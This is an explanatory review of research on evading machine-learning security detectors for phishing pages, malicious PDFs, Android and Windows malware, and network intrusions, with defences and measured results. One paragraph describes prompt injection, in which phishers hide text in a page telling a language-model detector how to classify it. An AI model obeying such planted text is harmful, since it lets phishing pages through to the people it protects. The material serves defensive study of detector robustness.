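An altered logo is useful to a phisher only if victims still trust the page. Lee and colleagues showed 30 students pairs of original and altered logos for up to five seconds each. On a five-point similarity scale, the students gave 66% of the pairs one of the top two ratings and 10% one of the bottom two. A real victim doesn't see the original alongside the copy, so the changes should be even harder to spot in practice. The researchers also report that 287 online workers mostly found the logos similar, but the average ratings they give are below 3 on a scale where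 5 means similar, so the result of that second study is unclear.

Ji and colleagues checked 500 images with the cruder changes themselves and judged that the changes were not easy to recognise. They did not run a user study of these changes, so this is weak evidence about how victims would react.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whole pages on 470 people, half of whom saw unaltered phishing pages and half altered ones. The participants recognised 51% of the unaltered pages as phishing. Typos raised this to 85%, but a new background image, extra pictures at the bottom of the page or a visible password left it between 50% and 56%. Only 4% of the comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background. People seem to notice wrong words much more readily than wrong design. However, the researchers chose these changes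 to evade a detector that reads HTML features, and the changes might not affect a logo matcher.

The study also included real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector based on visual similarity, some of which had blurred logos or patterned backgrounds. These pages fooled participants in 37% of views, compared with 49% for unaltered phishing pages. If the alterations caused the whole difference, the phishers lost about a quarter of their potential victims by evading the detector. A phisher would accept that loss if the detector would otherwise block the page. Participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people in everyday use would probably recognise fewer pages of either kind.

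A phisher can keep a page convincing to the victim and still evade the detector if the two see different things. In *I can’t recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues cite an average loading time of 7.2 seconds for web pages, but PhishIntention takes its screenshot after two seconds. They altered phishing pages so that the logo appeared gradually. When only a quarter of the logo was visible at the time of the screenshot, the detection rate of both Phishpedia and PhishIntention fell from 100% to 0%. VisualPhishNet seemed to resist the attack, but the researchers attribute this to a quirk that an attacker could easily get around.

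In a study of 247 people, participants generally noticed something different when elements took more than three seconds to load, but they still trusted 70% of the altered pages. The victim eventually sees the correct logo, so the phisher loses very little by delaying it. The researchers built a browser extension that warns users when a page seems designed to delay its elements. Taking the screenshot later might also help, but it would leave the victim unprotected for longer.

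### Asking a language model which brand it is

Newer detectors use a language model, often one that can also read images, to identify the brand a page imitates. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the same two steps as before, identifying the brand and then checking the domain. Such a model can recognise a brand from its name or from an unfamiliar version of its logo, which should remove some of Phishpedia's weaknesses.

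Ji and Kim compared such models with the older detectors on their 19,131 phishing pages and on 243 benign sites. They gave each language model a page's address, HTML and screenshot, and asked whether it was phishing. The models could also answer "uncertain".

| Detector | Phishing: flagged / uncertain | Benign: flagged / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% / 5% | 3% / 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% / 7% | 6% / 5% |
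| Qwen (open-source) | 65% / 30% | 1% / 31% |
| Phishpedia, extended brand list | 43% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| PhishIntention, extended brand list | 32% / 0% | 0.4% / 0% |

The commercial models caught more than twice as many phishing pages as Phishpedia. Their usefulness depends on how an operator handles uncertain cases. Blocking every page GPT-4.1 was uncertain about would raise detection to 99%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate from 3% to 25%. The test included only 243 benign sites, too few to show whether any of these detectors could keep false alarms within a limit of 0.1%. Newer models have replaced both commercial ones and may do better.

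In another test, Ji and Kim asked the models only to name the imitated brand. Given just a screenshot, the commercial models were right 93% to 95% of the time, and Qwen was right up to 92% of the time. Adding the address and the HTML did not reliably improve these results and sometimes made them worse. So a defender can identify the brand without the HTML, which phishers can easily rewrite, and lose little or no accuracy. Ji and Kim recommend using the HTML only when the screenshot doesn't provide enough information.

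Security is another reason to leave it out. A phisher can hide text in a page that tells the language model how to classify the page, an attack known as prompt injection. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested this on synthetic phishing pages and found that detectors with minimal instructions were highly vulnerable to it. The attack's success rate varied between models, and neither a model's size nor its scores on standard benchmarks reliably predicted its resistance. A defence called InjectDefuser gave the lowest attack success rate for every model. The test counted any answer other than "phishing" as a success for the attacker, including refusals and garbled output, so an operator could catch some of the successes it counted. Text that never appears on the screen can't reach a model that reads only the screenshot, although very faint text still might.

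Detectors built on language models still depend on what the screenshot captures. In the test with gradually appearing logos, one such detector, PhishLLM, caught only 30% of the pages when a quarter of the logo was visible. The two logo matchers caught none.

### Brands that the detector doesn't know

A detector with a fixed list of brands lets through any page that imitates a brand that isn't on the list. This has a limited effect on the total number of pages caught, because phishers concentrate on a few targets. Lin and colleagues found that the 100 most imitated brands accounted for 95.8% of phishing pages. The gap matters much more to customers of a small bank that the list leaves out.

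Adding a brand to the list doesn't require retraining. When Lin and colleagues trained Phishpedia's logo matcher on 130 brands and then added 51 new ones, it caught 87.5% of the pages imitating the new brands, about the same as its overall rate. But a longer list is not enough by itself. When Ji and Kim extended the list to cover 243 of the brands in their phishing data, up from 53, Phishpedia's detection rate rose only from 35% to 43%.

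*KnowPhish* automatically builds a large collection of brands, each with several logos and alternative names, and uses a language model to find brand names in a page's text. Another detector, DynaPhish, looks up unfamiliar brands through Google Search. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it raised no false alarms on the 2,500 benign snapshots, but it caught only 22% of a sample of 4,190 phishing pages and took over 13 seconds per page. Many of its misses were due to a rule about forbidden words in the titles of search results. Song and colleagues think computing costs and reliance on outside services generally make brand-matching detectors hard to use on a large scale.

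Language models don't need a list, because they learn about brands in training. But Ji and Kim drew their phishing pages from the 200 most commonly imitated brands, so their test provides little evidence of how far that knowledge extends. A model may do much worse on a regional credit union than on PayPal. And if a page offers a prize or a job under an invented company name, there is no genuine domain to compare it with.

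## Can malware detection rest on features that malware cannot do without?

A phishing page with a blurred logo or a new background can still fool a person who doesn't notice the change, but malware stops working if it loses a part it needs to run. A defender could therefore build a detector that uses only conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware's malicious function.

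In tests on PDF files, a detector restricted to eight conserved features, meaning features the malware needs in order to work, withstood a strong evasion attack every time. But it missed 11% of ordinary malware and flagged 4% of benign files. Other attacks hid conserved features from similar detectors without removing them. Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and using the conserved ones only to make simulated attacks more realistic during training.

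### Removing a PDF detector's six most important features

A PDF can carry malware because it can contain JavaScript and exploit flaws in the program that opens it. Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, built a detector that uses 202 features of a file's structure and metadata, such as the number of fonts and the length of the title. They repeatedly trained a random forest on nine tenths of a collection of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files and tested it on the rest. It mislabelled 0.14% of the test files.

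They then simulated an attacker who disguised the forest's six most important features by replacing their values in each malicious file with random numbers with the same average and spread as the values in benign files. The error rose to 22.3%. The benign half of the files was unchanged, so nearly all of these errors must have been missed malware, which means about 45% of the malware went undetected. Disguising just the number of fonts raised the error to 12.3%. Many malicious PDFs contain little besides the attack itself, which probably explains why their font counts stand out.

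Removing all six features raised the error on clean data only from 0.14% to 0.29%, because the other 196 features contain much of the same information. The simulated attack changes only those six, so it would leave the error at 0.29%.

This comparison may overstate the benefit of removal, because an attacker who knew about it could disguise the next most important features instead. The extra error may also matter more than it seems. It amounts to 15 more mistakes in 10,000 files, and Smutz and Stavrou don't report how many were false alarms. If all of them were, the false-alarm rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points. That would mean about 300 extra false alarms on the 100,000 files that the researchers collected mainly from a university network, only 297 of which were malicious.

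Smutz and Stavrou also tried keeping the six features but giving them benign-looking values in half of the malicious training files. The error was then 0.26% on clean data and 0.16% under the simulated attack, both lower than when the features were removed. This does not contradict the earlier proof that features an attacker can set freely are no help when every attacker adapts, because that proof assumes the attacker chooses the best values. Here the values were random, and Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge that some combinations could be illogical. The forest may have learned to recognise the fake values. When they altered all the malicious training files, the error under attack fell to 0.12%, lower than the original detector's error on clean data.

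The researchers chose the six features by their importance to the forest, not by how easily an attacker could change them. Two of the six count references to JavaScript. Smutz and Stavrou suspected that these counts might be hard to change, because JavaScript is often the most practical way to trigger an attack in a PDF. Removing these two may have discarded some of the evidence that attackers would find hardest to fake.

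### Finding what the malware needs

Tong and colleagues developed a way to find conserved features by experiment. They studied detectors that use yes-or-no features, where conserved features are easiest to define.

A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. An object's structural path is the shortest route to it through these references from the file's root. For example, /OpenAction/JS leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file. The detector SL2013 records whether each of 6,087 common paths is present. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing, which leaves 961 features. A third detector, PDFRate, is based on Smutz and Stavrou's work. Tong and colleagues used two versions of a reconstruction of PDFRate with the 135 publicly documented features, one with the full values and one that records only whether each value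 is zero.

Their procedure for finding conserved features has three steps:

1. Delete each path's objects from a malicious PDF in turn, and open the resulting file in a sandbox, an isolated system that watches for malicious behaviour. If the file still behaves maliciously, it didn't need that path. Otherwise the path becomes a candidate.
2. Replace the objects of each candidate path with objects from a benign PDF. If the file still behaves maliciously, drop the candidate.
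3. Pool the candidates from all the malicious files. Drop a path, along with any paths that depend on it, if the files that work without it outnumber the files that need it by at least three to one.

Suppose that ten malicious files need a certain path and 25 others contain it but work without it. The path stays on the list because 25 is less than three times ten. It would be removed if 30 files contained it but worked without it. A feature can therefore count as conserved even if nearly three quarters of the malicious files that contain it don't need it.

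To transfer the results to PDFRate, Tong and colleagues deleted each conserved path from a file and noted which of PDFRate's features changed from yes to no. They also checked whether ordinary feature selection would find the same features. The table shows how many conserved features it selected when limited to as many features as there are conserved ones, and how many features it had to select to include them all.

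| Detector | All features | Conserved features | Conserved features found by ordinary selection | Features selected before all conserved ones were included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8 | 3 of 8 | 510 |
| Hidost | 961 | 7 | 3 of 7 | 154 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no version | 135 | 4 | 1 of 4 | 83 |

The two methods disagree because some of the most predictive features only reflect attackers' laziness. A missing author name is one example, and an attacker can easily add one. Conserved features, however, may not distinguish malicious PDFs from benign ones at all. Four of SL2013's eight conserved features involve JavaScript, but another is /Pages, which ordinary PDFs also need.

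### A detector with eight features

Tong and colleagues tested these detectors mainly with EvadeML, an attack developed by Xu and colleagues. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs, keeps the most promising variants, and builds on them for up to 20 rounds. It uses the detector's scores to guide the search and a sandbox to check that each variant is still malicious. Tong and colleagues measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML could not get past the detector.

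SL2013 had a robustness of 16% with all its features and 100% when trained only on the eight conserved features. A linear detector that used eight features chosen by ordinary feature selection did poorly.

The perfect score partly results from how the researchers chose the features. Their search used edits similar to EvadeML's and the same kind of sandbox. They listed a path because deleting or replacing its objects tended to stop the malicious behaviour, and EvadeML can't succeed with a file that no longer behaves maliciously.

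The restriction also made the detector much worse on clean data. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, it missed 11% of malware. A detector that used only the presence of JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-alarm rate and also withstood EvadeML. The other conserved features therefore added only three percentage points of detection.

Tong and colleagues call both detectors impractical. If the eight-feature detector performed the same way on the files that Smutz and Stavrou collected, it would catch about 264 of the 297 malicious files and raise nearly 4,000 false alarms. The forest with all 202 features caught all 297 and raised 243 false alarms.

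JavaScript is not indispensable to malware in general, since 14% of the malicious files contain none. A particular attack may need its JavaScript, but other malware can use a different method.

### Hiding a feature without removing it

Two other attacks defeated restricted detectors because the malware kept what it needed but the detector no longer recorded it.

In a reverse mimicry attack, the attacker adds malicious JavaScript to a benign PDF instead of disguising a malicious one. The attack requires no knowledge of the detector. It can evade SL2013 and Hidost because they record only common structural paths, and the JavaScript is placed on other paths. Hidost's restricted version still detected roughly 80% of these files. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on structure may be inherently difficult to make robust.

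The other attack, designed to exploit a flaw in the reconstruction's feature extractor, reduced the robustness of the restricted version of PDFRate to 0%. It disguises certain names inside the file so that a PDF reader still recognizes them but the extractor doesn't. All four of the restricted detector's features depend on that extractor, so the detector has no other evidence to use.

A defender could repair this flaw, but detectors can fail to find JavaScript even when nobody has designed an attack against them. Smutz and Stavrou tested PJScan, a detector that extracts the JavaScript from a PDF and classifies the code. It could process 85% of the malicious files in their training collection but only 17% of those in the later collection, so it could have caught at most 17% of the later files. Many of the files it couldn't process contained JavaScript in unusual or corrupted parts of the file.

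### Fixing the conserved features during training

Tong and colleagues found a better way to use conserved features, which keeps every feature in the detector and repeatedly trains it on simulated attacks, a form of adversarial training. In each round, a program searches for altered versions of the malicious files that the current detector classifies as benign. The researchers add these to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain the detector.

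The simulated attack edits feature values directly. It starts from a malicious file's features x_M and looks for new values x that minimise

f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²

where f(x) is the detector's score and the sum measures how much the features have changed. For yes-or-no features, the sum is the number of features that the attack has flipped. The weight λ discourages large changes. Tong and colleagues add one constraint, that xᵢ must equal x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature. The attacker can change any of the others.

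This constraint makes each simulated file keep the features that the malware is supposed to need. Without it, the simulated attacker can delete the JavaScript features from a malicious file's list and leave values that describe a harmless PDF. Training then teaches the detector to flag such values, which probably leads to false alarms on benign files and little protection against realistic attacks.

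The table shows robustness to EvadeML after different kinds of training.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost | PDFRate, yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files only | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| Adding files altered by EvadeML | 96% | 98% | Not needed |
| Adding simulated attacks, any feature can change | 62% | 70% | 100% |
| Adding simulated attacks, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% | 100% |
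| Adding simulated attacks, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% | 100% |

Fixing the conserved features raised robustness by 25 points for SL2013 and 30 for Hidost, compared with letting every feature change. It also reduced the loss of accuracy on clean data. The AUC was about 99.8% for Hidost and above 99.9% for the other two detectors, although at extremely low false-alarm rates, detection fell slightly for SL2013 and somewhat more for Hidost. The retrained SL2013 was 13 points less robust to EvadeML than the eight-feature version, but it kept nearly all of the original accuracy.

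The choice of features to fix had large and inconsistent effects. For SL2013, fixing only the JavaScript features worked better than fixing all the conserved ones, but for Hidost it worked much worse. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on this is mixed. A defender applying the method to another file type can't assume that an expert's list of essential features will be good enough.

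A simpler change can sometimes help as much. The version of PDFRate with full values had a robustness of 2%, while the version with yes-or-no features reached 100% without retraining and kept an AUC above 99.9%. This is possibly because adding more of something already in the file changes a count but not a yes-or-no feature. However, the researchers describe the result as a surprise and don't test this explanation.

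### Why retraining survives when the conserved features fail

The retrained detectors also withstood the attacks that defeated the restricted ones. When attackers exploited the flaw in the extractor, PDFRate's restricted version caught none of the files, but the version retrained with conserved features held fixed caught 98%. The retrained Hidost caught 97% under reverse mimicry, according to slides by Tong and colleagues.

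The retrained detectors still use every feature, so an attack that hides a few of them leaves other evidence. Training also makes the detector less dependent on any small group of changeable features, because the simulated attacker keeps exploiting such groups. The penalty on large changes probably helps too, because the simulated files keep many of their original features, which the detector can still learn from.

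The constraint on conserved features explains only part of this robustness. A version of PDFRate trained on simulated attacks that could change any feature caught 100% of the files that used the extractor flaw, slightly more than the version with the constraint. But the constraint made a large difference for Hidost under reverse mimicry, where the version trained without it caught only 47%.

Training on EvadeML's own files gave much less protection against other attacks. After this training, Hidost caught 98% of EvadeML's files but only 28% of those made by reverse mimicry. For the version of PDFRate that uses full feature values, robustness fell from 96% against EvadeML to 6% against an attack that makes malicious files imitate benign ones. MalGAN, an attack that adds benign-looking features, reduced the robustness of most detectors trained on EvadeML to 0%, while detectors trained with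 conserved features held fixed stayed at 100%.

None of these tests combines the attack methods. Reverse mimicry and the extractor attack don't use the detector's scores. EvadeML does, but it doesn't deliberately hide the JavaScript from the extractor. A harder test of whether the retrained detector can work without the conserved features would hide those features and then use the detector's scores to disguise the others.

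Training on edited feature values has worked less well for other kinds of malware. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that it did not make Android detectors robust enough against attacks on real apps, although training on attacked apps did help. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports no noticeable benefit for a malware detector, even when the simulated attacks followed domain constraints and had four times the budget. The real attack changed the features in different directions from the simulated ones. Neither study held conserved features fixed as Tong and colleagues did, so these results don't refute their method, but they make it risky to assume that the method would work as well outside PDFs.

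### Forty features of Windows programs

A more recent test of feature removal on Windows malware uses 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues chose by hand. The table compares them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Robustness here is the share of 200 detected malicious programs that stayed detected under every one of eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds.

| Model | AUC, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER | Robustness, 40 features |
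|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 89.9% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 93.5% |

The random forest lost only 1.6 points of AUC and gained 17.5 points of robustness. The test was demanding in one respect, since it used 550 malware families not in the training data. But AUC doesn't measure how much detection the forest lost at the low false-alarm rates an antivirus program needs.

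Most of the 40 features are not conserved in Tong and colleagues' sense. For example, malware doesn't need a particular number of imported functions to do harm, and an author with the source code could reduce that number. Other features, such as a missing digital signature, may indicate that someone has tampered with the file.

Gimenez and colleagues are sceptical of using only features that are hard to change. They argue that attackers can at least partly change almost any feature of a program, usually by adding something to it. Their results suggest that partial resistance is still useful against automated attacks, although an attacker who spends more than a minute on each attack might do better.

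They also tested choosing the features automatically. Using 1,033 examples of attacked programs, they compared each altered program with its original and discarded every feature whose value an attack had lowered. A random forest with the remaining features had an AUC of 95.2% and a robustness of 100%, better than the hand-picked set on both measures. This method doesn't require an expert to predict what attackers can do, but it can only discard features that were lowered in the examples. The examples and the final test came from the same attack software, so the 100% robustness is weak evidence that the detector would withstand new attacks.

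### Android attacks that only add

Many attacks on Android detectors leave the malware intact and add code from benign apps. Using features that malware needs isn't enough to stop these attacks, because the added features may outweigh the needed ones in the detector's decision.

*TIF* (2025) describes a method that trains Android detectors to rely on behaviour that stays the same as malware evolves. For example, the malware families Airpush and Hiddad use different code, but both download advertisements over the internet and so request permission to use it. Relying on such shared behaviour helps a detector recognise new versions of old malware. But when Herzog and colleagues tested TIF against an attacker who knew the model and could add pieces of benign apps to malware, the attack succeeded on 100% of the malware that TIF had detected. The attack could not remove any of the stable features,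 so it must have worked by adding features that looked benign.

Herzog and colleagues propose a monotone detector called MalSets. A neural network converts each feature of an app into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest value that any feature produces. It then combines these maxima into a score, using weights that are never negative. Adding a feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so it can't lower the score.

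The detector was trained on apps from Google Play in 2021, updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. None of five kinds of additive attack evaded it. On clean data, its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious, was 38.4%, about 20% lower than the 48.1% for the same design without the restriction on its weights. Similar restrictions lowered the F1 scores of three older detectors by between 23% and 65%.

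With a fixed list of 10,000 features, 32% of the malicious apps had a benign counterpart that contained all the same features. A monotone detector scores that benign app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without flagging the benign app too. MalSets uses every feature, including ones that first appear after training, which reduced the share to 3%. Collecting more features, instead of cutting the list to a handful, can therefore help a defender who relies on evidence that malware can't remove.

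The guarantee still depends on malware keeping its malicious features. Herzog and colleagues note that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but they don't test this. To address the problem, *From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) proposes detecting what an app does instead of the permissions and functions associated with it. The paper argues that a malicious app can drop conspicuous permissions and obscure its code but can't drop the harmful behaviour, to the extent that its code carries out that behaviour. But an app that downloads its harmful code after installation may contain little of that behaviour when the detector examines it.

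## What do network intrusion detectors lose when changeable features are removed?

The measured loss ranges from almost nothing to more than an operator could accept. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, found that botnet detectors became unusable without their changeable features, while elShehaby and Matrawy found hardly any loss on three other datasets. The studies differ on which features an attacker controls, and some of the datasets are so easy that a detector can lose many of its features and still score close to 100%.

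### What a detector reads from a connection

Network intrusion detectors look for hostile traffic, such as password guessing, floods of requests, or infected machines contacting their controllers. Many read network flows, which are records that each summarise one connection between two machines but leave out the content sent. Flows take less storage than the full traffic, are faster to analyse and expose less private data.

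In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) built a detector on 20 flow features, including the connection's duration, the bytes sent in each direction, the number of packets, the protocol, and the port numbers, which identify the service at each end. An attacker can control some of these features more than others.

| Feature | How an attacker could change it | What limits the change |
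|---|---|---|
| Duration, gaps between packets | Add delays | Delays weaken some attacks, such as floods |
| Bytes and packets sent | Add junk data or extra packets | Packets have a maximum size |
| Destination address and port | Contact another machine or service | The traffic no longer reaches its target |
| Protocol | Use a different one | The receiving service may not understand it |
| Bytes and packets sent back | Provoke different replies | The other machine decides what to send |

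One change to a connection usually affects several features. If a connection carries 1,000 bytes in two seconds and the attacker adds a two-second delay, its duration doubles and its rate falls from 500 to 250 bytes per second.

How easily an attacker can change a feature also depends on who controls the machine at the other end of the connection. When an attacker floods a company's web server, that server determines the replies, so the attacker can't easily change them. But when an infected machine contacts the attacker's server, the attacker controls both ends and can pad the replies or move the server to another port.

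### A large loss on botnet traffic

A botnet is a group of infected machines that take orders from a controlling server. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a public collection of more than 20 million flows, some from machines infected with one of seven botnet families. They trained a separate detector for each family, using a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. In every test set, 15% of the flows were malicious.

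Their simulated attacker slightly increased each malicious flow's duration, bytes and packets. The detection rate fell to about a third of its original level.

They then retrained the detectors without any feature related to those three quantities. The severity of the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped to 0 because the attack altered only features that had been removed. But on clean data, precision, detection rate, F1 and accuracy all fell well below what the researchers considered acceptable for any intrusion detector. They note that a defender could lose less performance by dropping only the changeable features that have little influence on the decision, but some evasion attacks would still be possible.

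The feature list in the other 2019 study, which used the same kind of traffic, may explain why the loss was so large. Nine of the 20 features measure duration, bytes or packets, or combine them into rates and ratios. If the retrained detectors started from a similar list, they kept little beyond ports, protocol, connection state and address types.

That study also shows how much robustness a detector could gain while keeping every feature. On clean data, an ordinary random forest with all 20 features caught an average of 96.8% of botnet flows. When the attacker made the largest changes, adding up to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets, the same forest caught only about 15%.

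Apruzzese and colleagues then tried a two-stage method called distillation. The first forest gives each training flow a score equal to the share of its trees that vote "malicious", so 69 votes from 100 trees give a score of 0.69. The second forest learns to predict these scores instead of yes-or-no labels, which should make it less sensitive to small changes.

The distilled detector caught 97.5% of botnet flows on clean data, so it avoided the loss that feature removal caused there. It caught only about half of the most heavily altered flows, but clearly did better than the ordinary forest in 759 of 810 attack tests. The first forest trained on all the botnet flows, including those later used for testing, which may have inflated the results.

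### Dropping whatever an attack moves most

In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues at the University of the West of England used a simulated attack to choose which features to drop. They trained a classifier on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of normal and hostile traffic, to recognise distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target. The classifier was 100% accurate on clean data.

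Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates for each feature whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the list of feature values, J is the model's error, ∇J gives the direction in which changing each feature increases that error, and ε sets the size of the change. The attack shifts all the features at once. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

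McCarthy and colleagues then removed the feature that the attack had shifted most, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process. Accuracy under attack rose to 78.6%, with no loss on clean data. The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were 15 points before the removals and 8 points after.

Stronger attacks required removing more features. At ε = 0.05, reducing the set to about 50 features cancelled the attack's effect. At 0.10, only a set of about 20 did so, and at 0.15 even 20 features were too many.

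When the researchers instead kept the 20 features that mattered most to the classifier, it resisted the attack fairly well, but its accuracy on clean data fell to only about 85%. The most important feature was the total length of the packets sent by the client, which a real attacker can increase with padding.

Neither approach measures what a real attacker can do. FGSM alters a destination port just as it alters a packet length, although changing the port would send the traffic to the wrong service. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic attack would have to leave some features unchanged. They also say their near-perfect results on clean data may be a sign of overfitting, where a classifier learns peculiarities of its training data.

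### The Perturb-ability Score

elShehaby and Matrawy instead score each feature by how easily an attacker could change it in real traffic. Their Perturb-ability Score, which they introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025, runs from 0 (extremely hard to change) to 1 (easy to change). It has five components.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports, and fields such as the service or connection state; otherwise 1 |
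| Number of possible values | 0.5 for a two-valued feature, rising steadily to 1 at 255 values; 0 if the feature never varies |
| Links to other features | 0.5 + 0.5/2ⁿ, where n is the number of correlated features |
| Access | 0 if the feature depends on replies or other connections and has no link to what the attacker sends; 0.5 if it is linked to several features the attacker controls; otherwise 1 |
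| Dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for averages, standard deviations and similar measures; otherwise 1 |

The total is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five values multiplied together:

PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

If any component is 0, the total is 0. Components of 0.5 only lower it.

An attacker can use a single delay to lengthen the longest gap between two packets from the client, and this gap can take many values. If it is correlated with two other features, its components are 1, 1, 0.625, 1 and 1, and its score is 0.625^(1/5), or 0.91. The average gap is harder to control because it depends on every packet the client sends, so its last component is 0.5. If it is also correlated with two other features, its score is 0.79. The destination address scores 0 because one of its components is 0.

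Correlations between features lower the score because an attacker may want to raise one feature and lower another, which is difficult if the two move together. The penalty is small because some attackers change traffic without calculating which direction would help.

Features count as highly changeable if they score 0.87 or more, which is the score of a feature with one component at 0.5 and the others at 1. Only features that score 0 count as hard to change, and those in between count as medium. In UNSW-NB15, a dataset with nine categories of attack, 25 of the 47 features are hard to change, 4 are medium and 18 are highly changeable. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which includes password guessing and denial-of-service attacks, 38 of the 88 features are hard to change, 19 are medium and 31 are highly changeable.

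The strictest version of the defence keeps only the features that score 0. Except for features that never vary, whether a feature scores 0 depends on two yes-or-no judgements: whether changing it would break the connection or the attack, and whether the attacker can reach it. The other components of the score affect only the ranking of features that the defender will discard.

Judgements about which features are hard to change can shift. The November 2024 version of *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (Matrawy, 2024) counted 26 such features in UNSW-NB15, and the revised version counted 25.

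### Hardly any loss on clean data

The next table shows the F1 scores of detectors trained on all the features and of detectors trained on only the hard-to-change ones. The third dataset, MCFP, is recorded traffic from malware and ordinary machines.

| Model | UNSW-NB15: all / hard-to-change | CSE-CIC-IDS2018: all / hard-to-change | MCFP: all / hard-to-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.57% / 95.44% | 99.97% / 99.98% | 99.95% / 99.90% |
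| Support vector machine | 95.43% / 95.43% | 99.91% / 99.89% | 98.52% / 98.91% |
| Random forest | 96.07% / 95.85% | 99.99% / 99.98% | 100% / 100% |
| Convolutional network | 95.73% / 95.43% | 99.97% / 99.96% | 99.90% / 100% |

The largest loss is 0.3 points. In three of the twelve comparisons, the smaller feature set did slightly better.

On MCFP, elShehaby and Matrawy attacked the detectors by adding a few random bytes to real packets, without knowledge of the model. They also ran two feature-space attacks on UNSW-NB15 that stayed within some of the limits of real traffic. One used the detector's responses to queries, and the other used full knowledge of the detector.

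| Dataset and attack | Model | Attack success, all features | Attack success, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCFP, padding TCP / UDP packets | Neural network | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MCFP, padding TCP / UDP packets | Support vector machine | 22.5% / 39.4% | 0% / 0% |
| MCFP, padding TCP / UDP packets | Random forest | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MCFP, padding TCP / UDP packets | Convolutional network | 0% / 38.4% | 0% / 0% |
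| UNSW-NB15, queries | Gradient-boosted trees | 19.8% | 0% |
| UNSW-NB15, full knowledge | Neural network | 59.7% | 0% |

In the UNSW-NB15 tests, the researchers masked the changeable features instead of retraining the detectors without them. Masking replaces each feature with a fixed neutral value while the detector runs. It is quick, but a model that has learned to rely on those features may fail without them. On MCFP, masking cut the support vector machine's detection rate on clean data from 99.7% to 30.6%, whereas retraining without the features did no harm.

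Adversarial training was nearly as effective against the two feature-space attacks, reducing their success to 0.8% and 3.9%. Generating the training examples took about 40 minutes for each attack, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect the defense to protect mainly against the attacks used in training.

The zeros in the last column don't show that the remaining features are hard to change. elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed eight papers on attacks that alter real traffic and found that most of the affected features had high scores. But their list also includes the number of bytes the server sends back, which padding or extra requests may influence.

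MCFP raises another problem because it contains malware traffic. If the malware contacts its own controlling server, the attacker can choose the destination port and shape the replies, so some features that score 0 may be easy to change. The botnet detectors with the large loss excluded all byte-related features, including bytes received. Part of the contrast between the two results may therefore come from how much each defender removed, though the datasets and original feature lists also differ.

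### Fewer features or harder ones?

Using fewer features does not necessarily make a detector harder to attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They varied the number of layers, the number of features and other design choices, and attacked the networks with FGSM and two methods that repeat it in smaller steps.

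This time they chose features by predictive importance instead of changeability. They ranked the 123 features available after preprocessing by how much each differed between classes compared with its variation within each class, and kept the highest-ranked ones. The table gives the range across five networks, with one to five hidden layers.

| Features kept | F1, clean data | Detection rate, clean data |
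|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96.0–97.8% | 94.7–95.8% |
| 30 | 99.5–99.98% | 99.91–99.98% |
| 123 | 99.7–99.96% | 99.96–99.98% |

The top 12 features account for about 95% of the total importance, but detectors that used only these missed 4% to 5% of attacks. Detectors that used 30 features missed less than 0.1%. The difference probably arises because the ranking scores each feature separately. Several of the top 12 may carry the same information, while a feature that helps only in combination with others ranks too low.

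Attack success generally rose with the number of features, but at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 the 12-feature networks were easier to evade than the 30-feature ones, probably because each remaining feature had more influence on the output.

A simple linear detector shows why feature count is a poor guide to robustness. Suppose that its score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights wᵢ. An attack that shifts every feature by ε in the most damaging direction changes the score by

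ε × Σ |wᵢ|

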